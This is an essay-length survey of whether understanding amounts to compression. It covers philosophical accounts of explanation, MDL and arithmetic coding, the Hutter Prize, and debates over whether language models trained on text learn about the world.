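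The stroke does help with a different subject. Jean Nicod used it in 1917 to reduce the axioms of propositional logic to one, and Wolfram (2018), in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, describes finding another single axiom by computer in January 2000, after he had shown that there couldn't be a simpler one. These axioms are hopeless for checking an everyday argument, but someone who wants to know how simple a starting point logic can have learns something important from them.

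### Causes and explanations

Many philosophers think that understanding an event means grasping what it depends on. On an account that draws on James Woodward's work, people who understand a system can anticipate how changing one part would change the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics, who can do this even with engines they haven't seen before.

Counting bits doesn't by itself distinguish causes from effects. Suppose that storms come on half of all days, and that the barometer falls before 90% of the storms and on 10% of the other days. If we know the barometer readings for 1,000 days, the record of storms takes 469 bits instead of 1,000, the same figure as for the biased coin. If we know the storms, the record of readings also takes 469 bits instead of 1,000. Mutual information is always the same in both directions. The theory that falling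 barometers cause storms therefore compresses these records just as much as the theory that coming storms make barometers fall, and takes about as many bits to state.

The two theories make different predictions about what happens when somebody moves the needle by hand. Suppose somebody sets it every morning by tossing a coin. Anyone who thinks the needle controls the weather will still expect a 90% chance of a storm when the needle is low, and will need about 1,737 bits to encode the next 1,000 days of weather, while someone who ignores the needle will need only 1,000 bits.

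In *Unification*, Gijsbers raises the related objection that Kitcher's theory doesn't show why causes explain their later effects and not the other way round. Gijsbers also argues that unification can't distinguish laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true.

Michael Strevens's account of explanation starts with an event's causal history and removes every detail that made no difference to whether the event happened. If Rasputin survived the poison in his teacakes and then drowned, the explanation of his death should mention the river and leave out the poison. The result is usually short, and Wilkenfeld says his own account will usually agree with Strevens's, since a detail that made no difference takes up space without providing useful information. But Strevens removes details because they made no difference, and the explanation is short only as a result of that.

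Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding why something happened is just knowing a correct explanation of it, and that this takes no special mental ability. Bradford Skow objects that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red. Others reply that most of us understand why our eyes water when we chop onions, though we know nothing about the mechanism. If they are right, a person can understand something a little by knowing one fact about its cause, and that fact doesn't seem to compress anything.

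Wilkenfeld answers the causal accounts by pointing out that people understand mathematics, where nothing causes anything. In some contexts, he says, understanding the assassination of Archduke Ferdinand mainly means knowing one of its effects, that it led to the First World War. He had forgotten who Ferdinand was, but knowing about the war let him work out that the killers were foreigners and that the victim was important. These examples are a good reason to think that understanding involves more than knowing causes. He also grants that explaining why an event happened always requires causes, because on his view someone who asks why is asking for causal information. A description that answers such a question therefore has to include causes as well as be short.

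Another objection draws on Aristotle, who thought that a person with practical wisdom judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules. If some of the deepest understanding is hard to summarize, it seems odd to equate understanding with a short description. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a description needn't be in words. A wise person can't have stored every detail of every dilemma they faced, so they must have kept something more compact that helps them see what matters in a new one. This is plausible, but the only evidence Queloz and Beckmann offer for the compression is that wise people cope with new cases. A person might also do that by comparing each new case with a great many remembered ones, which would involve far less compression.

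### The domino computer

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that having a world model, even one that accurately represents a system's states, isn't enough for understanding. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

One of their cases comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer that tests whether a number is prime, made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test 641, we line up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and push the first. Dominoes fall along the divisor stretch if the network finds a divisor, and along another stretch if it finds none. Suppose someone asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, we can answer that none of its neighbours fell, and explain the neighbours in the same way. But the answer that helps us understand is that 641 is prime.

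This is a problem for the view that tracking states is enough, but it gives some support to the compression view. A person who knows what the network computes can replace a very long record of falling dominoes with one fact about 641, and can also predict which stretch will fall for 642.

Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. They object that if states can be as abstract as we like, we can protect the theory from any failure by adding more of them, and we have simply put the understanding into the states. A conference reviewer of their paper found this circular, saying that Gupta and Pruthi had defined world models narrowly and then complained that world models left things out. The reviewer also asked why including the concept of a prime would make the theory untestable. Gupta and Pruthi answered that without a fixed level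 of abstraction, we can describe anything as a world model after the fact.

The worry about adding states afterwards is fair, but we can also name the concept in advance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose testing whether a simple function can read a given state from a network's internal activity. We could apply this test to "the input is prime" just as we apply it to the pieces on a board, and a network could fail it. The domino example is therefore a reason to ask which concepts a world model contains, but it doesn't rule out that a model with the right concepts would be enough for understanding.

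### Why people want short theories

Queloz and Beckmann instead ask why people have a concept of understanding. We constantly rely on pilots, doctors and teachers, and we want the ones who will cope when something unusual happens. Their past record takes a long time to collect and mostly covers routine cases. It is quicker to ask them to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if something were different. On this account, people came to care about understanding because it is a good sign of competence that will hold up in new conditions. But understanding isn't the same as competence. Achilles, for example, was formidable in battle largely because he was strong and fast.

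They propose that when we ask such questions, we are looking for a mental model. They take the idea from Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 about internal representations whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the thing they represent. A person with such a model can predict what will happen and doesn't need to store what she can predict.

Suppose someone has to report whether it rained in each hour of a day, which takes 24 bits. If she knows that a cold front brings six hours of continuous rain, on a day with one front she can report only the hour when the rain began. There are 19 possible starting hours, so this takes about 4.2 bits. She saves the other bits because she knows about fronts. Queloz and Beckmann accordingly describe compression as the "representational shadow" of understanding.

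Their definition says that a system understands a domain if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that makes data in that domain easier to predict and compress. They count understanding as deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and more widely applicable. So they treat compression as a result of understanding and also as part of how they measure it. Their clearest disagreement with Wilkenfeld is that they require the model to reflect the structure of the domain, while he requires a short, accurate description that generates useful information.

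They describe the formation of a mental model as an attempt to minimise

L(D|M) + λ · L(M).

This is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model plus the number needed to describe the model, as in MDL, except that λ (lambda) sets how much each bit of the model counts. At λ = 1 it is ordinary MDL. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law might have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in the particulars of one culture might set it low.

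For the run of 1,000 coin flips with 900 heads, stating the bias gives a total of 469 + 5λ and making no prediction gives 1,000, so the bias is worth stating unless λ is above about 106. Low values are more of a problem, because they can make it better to store the full list of flips as the model. The list's total is 1,000λ, which at λ = 0.4 is 400, compared with 471 for the bias. With the cleverer code that stores the list in 474 bits, the list has the lower total at any λ below 1. Queloz and Beckmann say that a λ below 1 permits more complex models, but on past data it can also reward pure memorisation. They specify that the aim is to minimise the bits needed to encode future data, for which the list is useless. But a learner has only past data, so in practice λ can't go very low without some other protection against memorising.

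### Four pressures and opaque understanding

On their account, four pressures shape human understanding. The first is the need to predict, which reduces the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. By itself, this need would favour more and more complicated models, as long as each complication improved the predictions. The second is the limited capacity of the human mind, since people have to be able to store a model and manipulate it in thought. This rules out enormous models but doesn't require especially elegant ones.

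The other two pressures are social. People who want others to trust them need to show that they understand, often in a short conversation. A doctor who can state the principle behind a diagnosis will reassure a patient more than one who can say only that it feels right. People also need to pass on what they understand. This is harder, because a teacher has to give students enough of the model to use it themselves, whereas the doctor only has to show that she has one. Queloz and Beckmann think these needs explain why people aim for a few general principles that a teacher can explain in one sitting.

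They then sort forms of understanding by how long the model is and how well it predicts:

| | Predicts poorly | Predicts well |
|---|---|---|
| Long model | Nascent, such as Brahe's catalogue | Opaque, such as many neural networks and large climate models |
| Short model | Schematic, such as much of history | Elegant, such as Newton's laws |

Historians, for example, rarely have laws, but they have compact ideas about political pressures and human motives. These ideas help them discuss what might have happened if nobody had shot Archduke Ferdinand.

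A system trained only to predict has no need to convince or teach anyone. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect it to reach "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated to communicate. This would help explain why researchers find neural networks so hard to interpret. Freeborn describes a similar "fractured understanding". He argues that deep learning systems often understand their subjects to some extent, but that their competence tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally, rather than a few principles that work everywhere.

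Queloz and Beckmann support their expectation by pointing to existing systems, and they report no experiment that varies the pressures. Their argument also assumes that nothing else in training favours short models. Language models complicate the argument further, because people wrote much of the training text to explain things to one another. The principles in that text are already in a teachable form, and a model has to be able to reproduce them to predict the text well, though it may still make its predictions in a way that nobody could teach.

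### Which data and which tasks

Someone who identifies understanding with compression can answer most of these examples by specifying what the description has to cover. If the data are the past and future positions of the planets, the stenographer's shorthand saves nothing. If the task is everyday reasoning, the Sheffer stroke makes the total longer. The data can also include days when someone moves the barometer needle by hand, and photographs of cats outdoors. Wilkenfeld's definition already allows this, since it counts only information useful in the context.

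These answers work, but someone has to choose the data and the tasks, and counting bits doesn't settle which to choose. The information bottleneck has the same limitation, because someone has to supply its target. Most of what the rival accounts require can then be built into the choice of data and tasks. For example, anyone who insists that the data include the results of every possible intervention has in effect required a grasp of causes.

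The answers also make understanding harder to measure. Wilkenfeld hoped we might eventually compare people's understanding numerically, and we could at least try with a fixed record. But nobody has a record of all the planets' future positions, or of the weather that would have followed if someone had moved the needle.

Once we have fixed the data and the tasks, the identity view still makes one distinctive claim. It holds that if two people would give the same correct answers equally quickly in every relevant case, the one with the shorter description in her head understands more. Queloz and Beckmann explain the value of short models by limited memory, the need to convince and teach other people, and the risk of overfitting. None of these matters to a person who has unlimited memory, lives alone and already has a model that is right in every case. Yet by their definition, this person's understanding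 would still be deeper if the model were shorter, and their reasons don't explain why.

The choice of data is especially important for a language model because the training loss counts bits of text. The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting spelling and style, as well as facts. Freeborn therefore distinguishes whether a language model understands language from whether this gives it any understanding of the world, and he thinks the two questions call for different kinds of evidence.

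## The case that predicting text forces a model of the world

Some AI researchers argue that a model can't become very good at predicting text without also learning about the things the words describe. If they are right, a short enough code for text is also a short code for much of the world, and a model would have to understand much of the world to understand language well.

The argument has four steps:

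1. A better predictor of text is a better compressor of text.
2. People write text about a world, so facts about the world affect which words come next.
3. A predictor can improve for a while by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but past some point it can improve only by modelling whatever produced the text.
4. Training keeps improving predictions beyond that point, so it builds a world model.

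A theorem links prediction to compression, and hardly anyone denies that people write about the world. The other two steps are uncertain empirical claims, and either could fail on its own. There might always be an easier way to improve predictions slightly than modelling the world, or training might stall before it produces a world model.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding, which Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. The sender and receiver run the same predictor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. She keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides it the same way for the next symbol, and so on.

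Suppose she wants to report three days of weather, which were cloud, rain and rain. In each interval, sun gets the lowest part, cloud the middle and rain the top.

| Day | Predicted sun | Predicted cloud | Predicted rain | Actual weather | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Cloud | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Rain | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.15 |
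| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Rain | 0.71 to 0.8 | 0.09 |

She now needs binary digits that identify a range inside the last interval. Each digit halves the range, with 1 for the upper half and 0 for the lower. The string 11000 leaves the range from 0.75 to 0.78125, which lies between 0.71 and 0.8, so five digits are enough. The receiver sees that this range falls in cloud's part of the first interval, so the first day was cloudy. He then asks the predictor for the second day's probabilities, finds the range in rain's part, and continues in the same way.

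The final width is the product of the three probabilities, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, and the message's total surprisal is −log₂ 0.09, or about 3.47 bits. For any message with final width p, the sender can use a code whose number of digits is −log₂ p rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Strings with that many digits divide the line from 0 to 1 into equal pieces no wider than p/2, so at least one whole piece fits inside the interval. The code is therefore never more than 2 bits longer than the surprisal, however long the message is. A predictor that gave each kind of weather a probability of one third every day would end with an interval 1/27 wide, and the sender would need six digits.

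The proof holds wherever the probabilities come from. They could come from a theory of the atmosphere or from a barometer, and the same probabilities would give the same code. The theorem therefore can't show that a good predictor contains a theory of the weather.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does nearly as well as any predictor that anyone could program. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program q, of length ℓ(q) bits, a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. (No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) As set out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the probability it gives to a sequence x is

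S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x),

where the sum runs over all the programs. None of the terms is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

In other words, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most as many bits as q, plus the length of q. Suppose a program for "heads 90% of the time" is 200 bits long. The run of 1,000 flips takes 469 bits to encode with the right bias, so Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 669. For a million flips it needs at most about 469,200, so the overhead falls to at most 0.0002 bits per flip, even though the predictor started with no information about the coin.

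If some program of reasonable length describes the process that produces human text, Solomonoff's predictor will eventually predict text about as well as that program does. But the guarantee covers only the predictions. Other programs in the mixture might predict equally well in some other way, and we can't tell from the bound which programs the predictor relies on. The bound also doesn't apply to real language models, because no computer can run every program and nobody can compute S(x) exactly.

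### The Hutter Prize

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. In unfamiliar surroundings, his ideal agent uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to predict what each possible action would lead to, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. He and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since such an agent depends on its predictions, and good predictions yield short codes, Hutter argues that we can measure progress towards intelligence by compression.

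In 2006 he set up a contest to encourage it. Entrants must losslessly compress an extract from the English Wikipedia. Since 2020 the extract has been enwik9, a file of one billion bytes. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes intelligence as "a slippery concept", whereas "file sizes are hard numbers". According to the page, Wikipedia covers so much of what people know that the ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all of it.

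The listed Hutter Prize record is 110,793,128 bytes, including the decompressor, or 11.1% of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. Programmers have since prepared further entries, such as *cmix-obias*, which builds on the same family of programs. The prize pays out its €500,000 fund in proportion to the improvement, so an entry that shortened the record by 2% would win €10,000.

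The record fell only about 5% between the July 2019 baseline and 2024, a period in which language models went from writing passable paragraphs to passing professional exams. Part of the reason is that an entry may use only about 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours, and its size includes everything the decompressor needs, so a large pre-trained model can't compete. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file with looser limits, and neural networks do better there. Tommy He (2026) reports compressing the file to 105,388,353 bytes with *tufazip*, which was in second place in September 2026. The program stores a small pre-trained network of 4.33 megabytes, expands it to 163 million weights and keeps training it during compression. The decompressor repeats the training as it recovers the text, so the full set of weights doesn't need to be stored.

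Compressing one file better needn't mean much, because the rules let entrants tune a program to enwik9 alone, and the program may fail on every other input. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) asks whether the better entries learn syntax, semantics or "just formatting", and suspects that some recent ones are overfit to the file. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which involves choosing actions as well as predicting. A compressor only predicts, so the contest measures at best one ingredient of intelligence as he defines it.

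### Sutskever's detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument as applied to language models. In a public conversation in March 2023 with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, he asked the audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page the detective announces that the criminal is … and the next word is a name. Sutskever suggested that a reader has to understand the story to predict that word well.

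He also called text a projection of the world, as a shadow is a projection of an object. The processes that produce text include people's hopes, motives and circumstances, and a network that learns to predict the text learns a compressed representation of them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he answered the complaint that such a model learns only statistics by saying that, to compress the statistics well, it has to understand what in the world gives rise to them.

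Predicting the culprit's name in a detective story takes more than knowledge of common phrases, but understanding the plot may not be the only thing that helps. Suppose there are eight suspects. A predictor that gives each of them a probability of one eighth needs 3 bits to encode the name. Another predictor has learned from other novels that the culprit is rarely the first person accused or the one with the obvious motive, and so narrows the suspects to three. It needs about 1.6 bits, which saves nearly half without using any of the clues, although it would need the clues to save the rest.

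The falling stones raise a similar problem. Suppose a model is trained on many exercises in which a stone drops from some height and the answer is a time such as 4.1 seconds. It needs about 6.6 bits to encode the digits if it has learned only that there are two of them, and almost none if it has learned the square-root rule. But a model that has stored a table of heights and times can estimate the answer for a height between two entries, and it will nearly always be right to one decimal place. It would do badly only on heights far beyond the table, such as 500 metres if the table stops at 100. Whether prediction forces the model to find the rule therefore depends on how varied the exercises are and whether the rule is easier to learn than the table.

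The number of bits a correct deduction saves also matters, because the training loss counts every bit equally. *Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that Chinchilla, a large language model from 2022, compressed Wikipedia text to about 0.66 bits per character. At that rate, a novel of 80,000 words takes roughly 300,000 bits, and the culprit's name accounts for 3 of them. Even if a model followed every plot perfectly, predicting the culprit's name would hardly lower its loss.

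An experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, gives a more realistic idea of how few bits can separate a right answer from a wrong one. A small language model attempted a problem, asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revised it. On the easier tests in mathematics and science, this fixed between 23% and 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the stronger one could solve. The stronger model's answers to the questions took 10 bits, while writing out its full solutions would have taken thousands. (The small model did almost as well on some tests when it answered its own questions, so part of the gain came from having another try.)

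A defender of Sutskever can reply that a good grasp of a plot saves bits throughout the book, not only on the last page, because the murderer's guilt affects what she says and avoids saying. The ability to work out people's motives also helps with predicting letters, court reports and arguments on the internet. Even a rare saving adds up over trillions of words, and as training uses up the easier savings, the harder ones make up more of what is left. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to favor these abilities, but only experiments on trained models can confirm that the models learn them.

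### Compressing two data sets together

In August 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Sutskever gave a more formal argument for why learning from one collection of data should help with another. Take two data sets, X and Y, join them end to end and compress the result. A good enough compressor will describe whatever they have in common only once. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, the saving is

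K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y).

The 1,000-day records of the barometer and the storms show this, with ordinary code lengths in place of K. Encoding them takes 2,000 bits separately and 1,469 together, and the 531 bits saved come entirely from what they share. Sutskever proposed that pre-training works for the same reason. X might be a huge collection of text and Y a task we care about, and a model that has compressed X well has already found much of what it needs for Y.

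Nobody can compute K, so he offered neural networks as a practical substitute. A network's weights are a kind of program, and training searches for weights that give a short code. Developers can train one large network on everything instead of compressing Y after X. As evidence he pointed to image GPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that predicts the next pixel of a picture. Larger versions predicted pixels better, and their internal activity was more useful for recognising what a picture showed. He acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain why a linear function can read so much from a network's internal activity. This gap matters because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose testing for a world model by looking for such a function.

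A theorem from 2025 supports part of this reasoning. As Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, explain, it applies to a learner with n tasks and m examples of each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average error on new examples exceeds its average error on the training examples by no more than

√[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2mn],

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solutions to all the tasks together. Suppose there are ten tasks with 10,000 examples each, and δ is 0.05. If the solutions have nothing in common and take 5,000 bits each, L is 50,000 and the limit is 0.42. If they share enough that 20,000 bits describe them all, the limit falls to 0.26. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, which helps to explain how a network with billions of weights can learn something general.

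However, the theorem covers only new examples of the same tasks. It also doesn't specify what the shared bits describe. A collection of web pages may share not only facts with a task, but also formatting and stock phrases.

### Text models that compress pictures and sound

If predicting text teaches a model only about text, the model should be useless for compressing anything else. Grégoire Delétang and a team mostly at Google DeepMind tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They used the largest version of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on websites, books and code. They cut photographs into small greyscale patches, turned each patch into a row of 2,048 bytes, and did much the same with recordings of people reading aloud. Chinchilla then predicted each byte from the earlier ones in the same piece, and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to compress the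 bytes into a file.

According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, not counting the size of the model. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reached 30.3%. The paper's main results table gives weaker figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, but these still beat both formats.

The team also trained small networks only on Wikipedia. One with 3.2 million weights compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size, but its codes for the images and the speech were more than twice as long as the originals. Chinchilla must therefore have learned something more general than the habits of English prose. The team attributes its results to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. Chinchilla's compression rate improved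 over the course of each piece, as we would expect if it was learning the statistics of that piece along the way.

This is good evidence against the view that a large language model is only a table of phrases, but weaker evidence that it has a model of the world. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a system that used this pattern could save many bits without any model of what a cat is. When the team gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of pixels and had it generate the right half, the pictures were incoherent, though less noisy than those from gzip, a standard file compressor. The experiment may count against measuring understanding by compression, since Chinchilla compressed the photographs better than PNG while apparently having very little model of what was in them.

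Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding is Compression*, went further with a system called LMCompress, and a journal version followed in 2025 under the more modest title *Lossless data compression by large models*. They used models suited to each kind of data. For photographs they chose image GPT, and for speech they gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, some further training on recordings written out as strings of characters. Converted to compression rates, their results were:

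| Data | Best older format | Text model without further training | LMCompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 49% | 48% | 21% |
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| Speech (LJSpeech) | 31% | 25% | 16% |

The comparison in the first row is rough because the figure for the text model, Chinchilla, comes from the earlier greyscale patches. The further training on speech used only LibriSpeech but helped just as much with the other collection. For text, further training improved compression by 8.5% on medical abstracts and 38.4% on European legal documents.

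Li and colleagues conclude that better understanding leads to better compression, but they don't measure understanding separately. They show that a model compresses a kind of data better after training on it, and call what the model gained "understanding". Compression improved most for legal documents, perhaps because they repeat so many set phrases. Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues halved the size of compressed chatbot answers with small add-ons trained on text of the right kind. This training presumably taught the model more about how chatbots write than about the world.

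Their video results are even harder to explain by understanding. LMCompress also beat the standard video formats, although it compressed each frame as a separate picture, without using the frames before it. A system that understood a film of a falling stone ought to use the last frame to predict the next one. The paper also claims to beat Shannon's entropy limit, which no lossless code can do on average. Its codes are shorter than those of older methods because it predicts better, but they remain above the entropy of the source.

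Later work has extended the method. In *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a language model that beats both classical image formats and compressors built from other neural networks. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, applies the approach to the newer Qwen3 models. These results are strong evidence that large language models are general predictors, but they don't establish whether the models predict text by modelling what it is about.

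### Compression and test scores

A more direct approach is to check whether the models that compress text best also do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues did this with 31 models and 12 tests. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to be too new for the models to have seen in training. They then compared these figures with the models' scores on the tests, which covered general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

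Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher on average, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean an exact straight line. Within each of the three subjects, it was about −0.95. The researchers could estimate a model's average score from its compression alone, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The models came from different companies and differed in size, training data and design, so the pattern isn't limited to one family of models.

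The correlation was much weaker, however, when the text didn't match the skill being tested, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or general knowledge scores with the compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results because these models had probably seen some of the test questions in training and scored better than their compression predicted.

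These results may not show that compression brings understanding. Larger models trained on more data tend to get better at both compression and tests, so the two would be correlated even if neither produced the other. The two measurements also overlap. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the researchers took the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than asking it to write one. A model that gives high probabilities to true sentences will compress accurate text well and also score well on this test, more or less by definition.

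The relationship doesn't extend to every compressor. The Hutter Prize's record program, fx2-cmix, compresses enwik9 to 11.1% of its original size, and the smallest Chinchilla, with a billion weights, compresses it to 11.3%, not counting the weights. The comparison favors fx2-cmix, which learns from the whole file, while Chinchilla processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. Still, fx2-cmix would presumably fail any exam that the language model could pass. The correlation holds among similar systems trained on broad collections of text, and some of their skill at tests may come from that training rather than from compression itself.

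Even so, the study suggests that some of the bits a better model saves depend on facts and reasoning. If better compression past a certain point came only from spelling, style and stock phrases, we would have little reason to expect it to track mathematics scores so closely. We can't tell from a test score whether the model saves those bits by using general rules or by remembering a very large number of cases.

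It is also uncertain how far the pattern applies to the models of 2025 and 2026. He still relies on the 2024 study for the connection, and its newest models date from early that year. The researchers tested only base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training, because a model trained further to answer questions is no longer a general compressor of text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's test scores without improving how well it compresses web pages at all. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure whether those models still fit the pattern.

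## The case that a language model compresses text and not the world

Sceptics can accept that language models compress text very well and that the best compressors tend to do best on exams, yet still deny that the models have learned much about the world. People wrote the text, so a good code for it may mostly describe how people write.

### A blurry copy of the web

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking parts of a page only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same. The copied numbers were sharp, so there was no blur to alert the workers to the error.

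Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compares chatbots to this machine. (JPEG is a lossy format for compressing photographs.) He imagines someone storing a copy of the web on a server with only 1% of the space needed. The copy would have to keep statistical regularities in the text and discard the exact words, so it could answer questions only with the gist. On this view, the false statements chatbots make up are compression errors, like the wrong room areas.

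A model's weights can reproduce a text exactly when combined with extra bits that encode what the model doesn't predict, but a chatbot has only the weights. Suppose the weights narrow down a little-known chemist's year of birth to eight equally likely years. A lossless compressor would store 3 more bits to pick out the right one. A chatbot doesn't have those bits, so if it names a year, it has a seven in eight chance of being wrong.

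Losing details is compatible with understanding, since a person can understand chemistry well without remembering when any chemist was born. Chiang doesn't deny this, and he accepts the idea behind the Hutter Prize. He says the best way to compress a million examples of arithmetic would probably be to write a calculator program, but he objects that language models hadn't learned the rules of arithmetic. GPT-3, the 2020 model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but with five-digit numbers it was right only about 10% of the time. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, since few web pages contain a sum like 245 + 821. Its mistakes, though, suggested that it didn't carry the 1, although plenty of web pages explain how. Chiang thinks people credit chatbots with understanding because chatbots paraphrase, as a good student does, whereas a lossless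 copy of the web would only quote.

The arithmetic was good evidence about GPT-3, but it is weak evidence about current models, which can prove new theorems. Chiang also said the analogy would no longer apply if models produced text good enough to train new models on. Developers now train models on text that other models wrote, but they usually filter out the wrong answers first. Checking each copy against the plan would also keep photocopies of photocopies accurate, so the condition is only partly met.

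### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is given. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey, usually about something outside language. Understanding the expression means working out the intent. They conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation, because it has the expressions but never the intents.

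In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

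This argument poorly predicted what text-trained systems would be able to do. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. They have also been trained on far more than two people's messages, including a great deal of text about bears, sticks and how to tie things together.

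Another of Bender and Koller's examples shows why the web is a difficult case for their argument. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it what a given program will output. They call this test "patently unfair", since nothing in the training data connects programs with results. But colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which give the correct output of a program for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests has partial grounding, meaning a partial connection to something outside the text. But a language model receives unit tests as text, like the rest of its training data. The web also contains exam questions with answers and experiments with results, so if such text counts as grounding, language models have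 never learned from form alone.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. If the islanders had always called coconuts "mangoes" and mangoes "coconuts", the octopus would need exactly as many bits to encode their messages, so we can't tell from the length of its code which word refers to which fruit. The octopus could still learn that one of the fruits has a hard shell and grows on palms. Its internal activity might also track what was happening on the islands, which is what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look for in a world model. Whether that is enough for understanding depends on whether we require a connection to the fruit itself.

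### Predicting the wrong things

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to what language models are trained to predict. He has a commercial interest in being right, because he founded and chairs AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of system and, according to Brown University (2026), has raised over $1 billion.

LeCun argues partly from the quantity of data. In an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimates that the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, also about 100 terabytes in total. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it counts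 raw data. Most of what reaches a child's eyes is nearly the same as what reached them a moment earlier, so it contains much less information than its size suggests. Children born blind also grow up to understand the world.

His other argument is about what a system should predict, and it applies to video as well as text. In a September 2026 keynote to computer-vision researchers, transcribed in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来*, he describes a camera filming the corner of a room. The current frame doesn't show whether someone is about to walk in or the light is about to change, so a system can't predict every pixel of the next frame.

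In a film of a stone falling in front of a tree, each frame might take 10,000 bits to encode, with the stone's position accounting for 20 of them and the leaves for nearly all the rest. Training that counts every bit equally would reward a system more for predicting the leaves 1% better, which saves about 100 bits a frame, than for learning exactly how stones fall, which saves at most 20.

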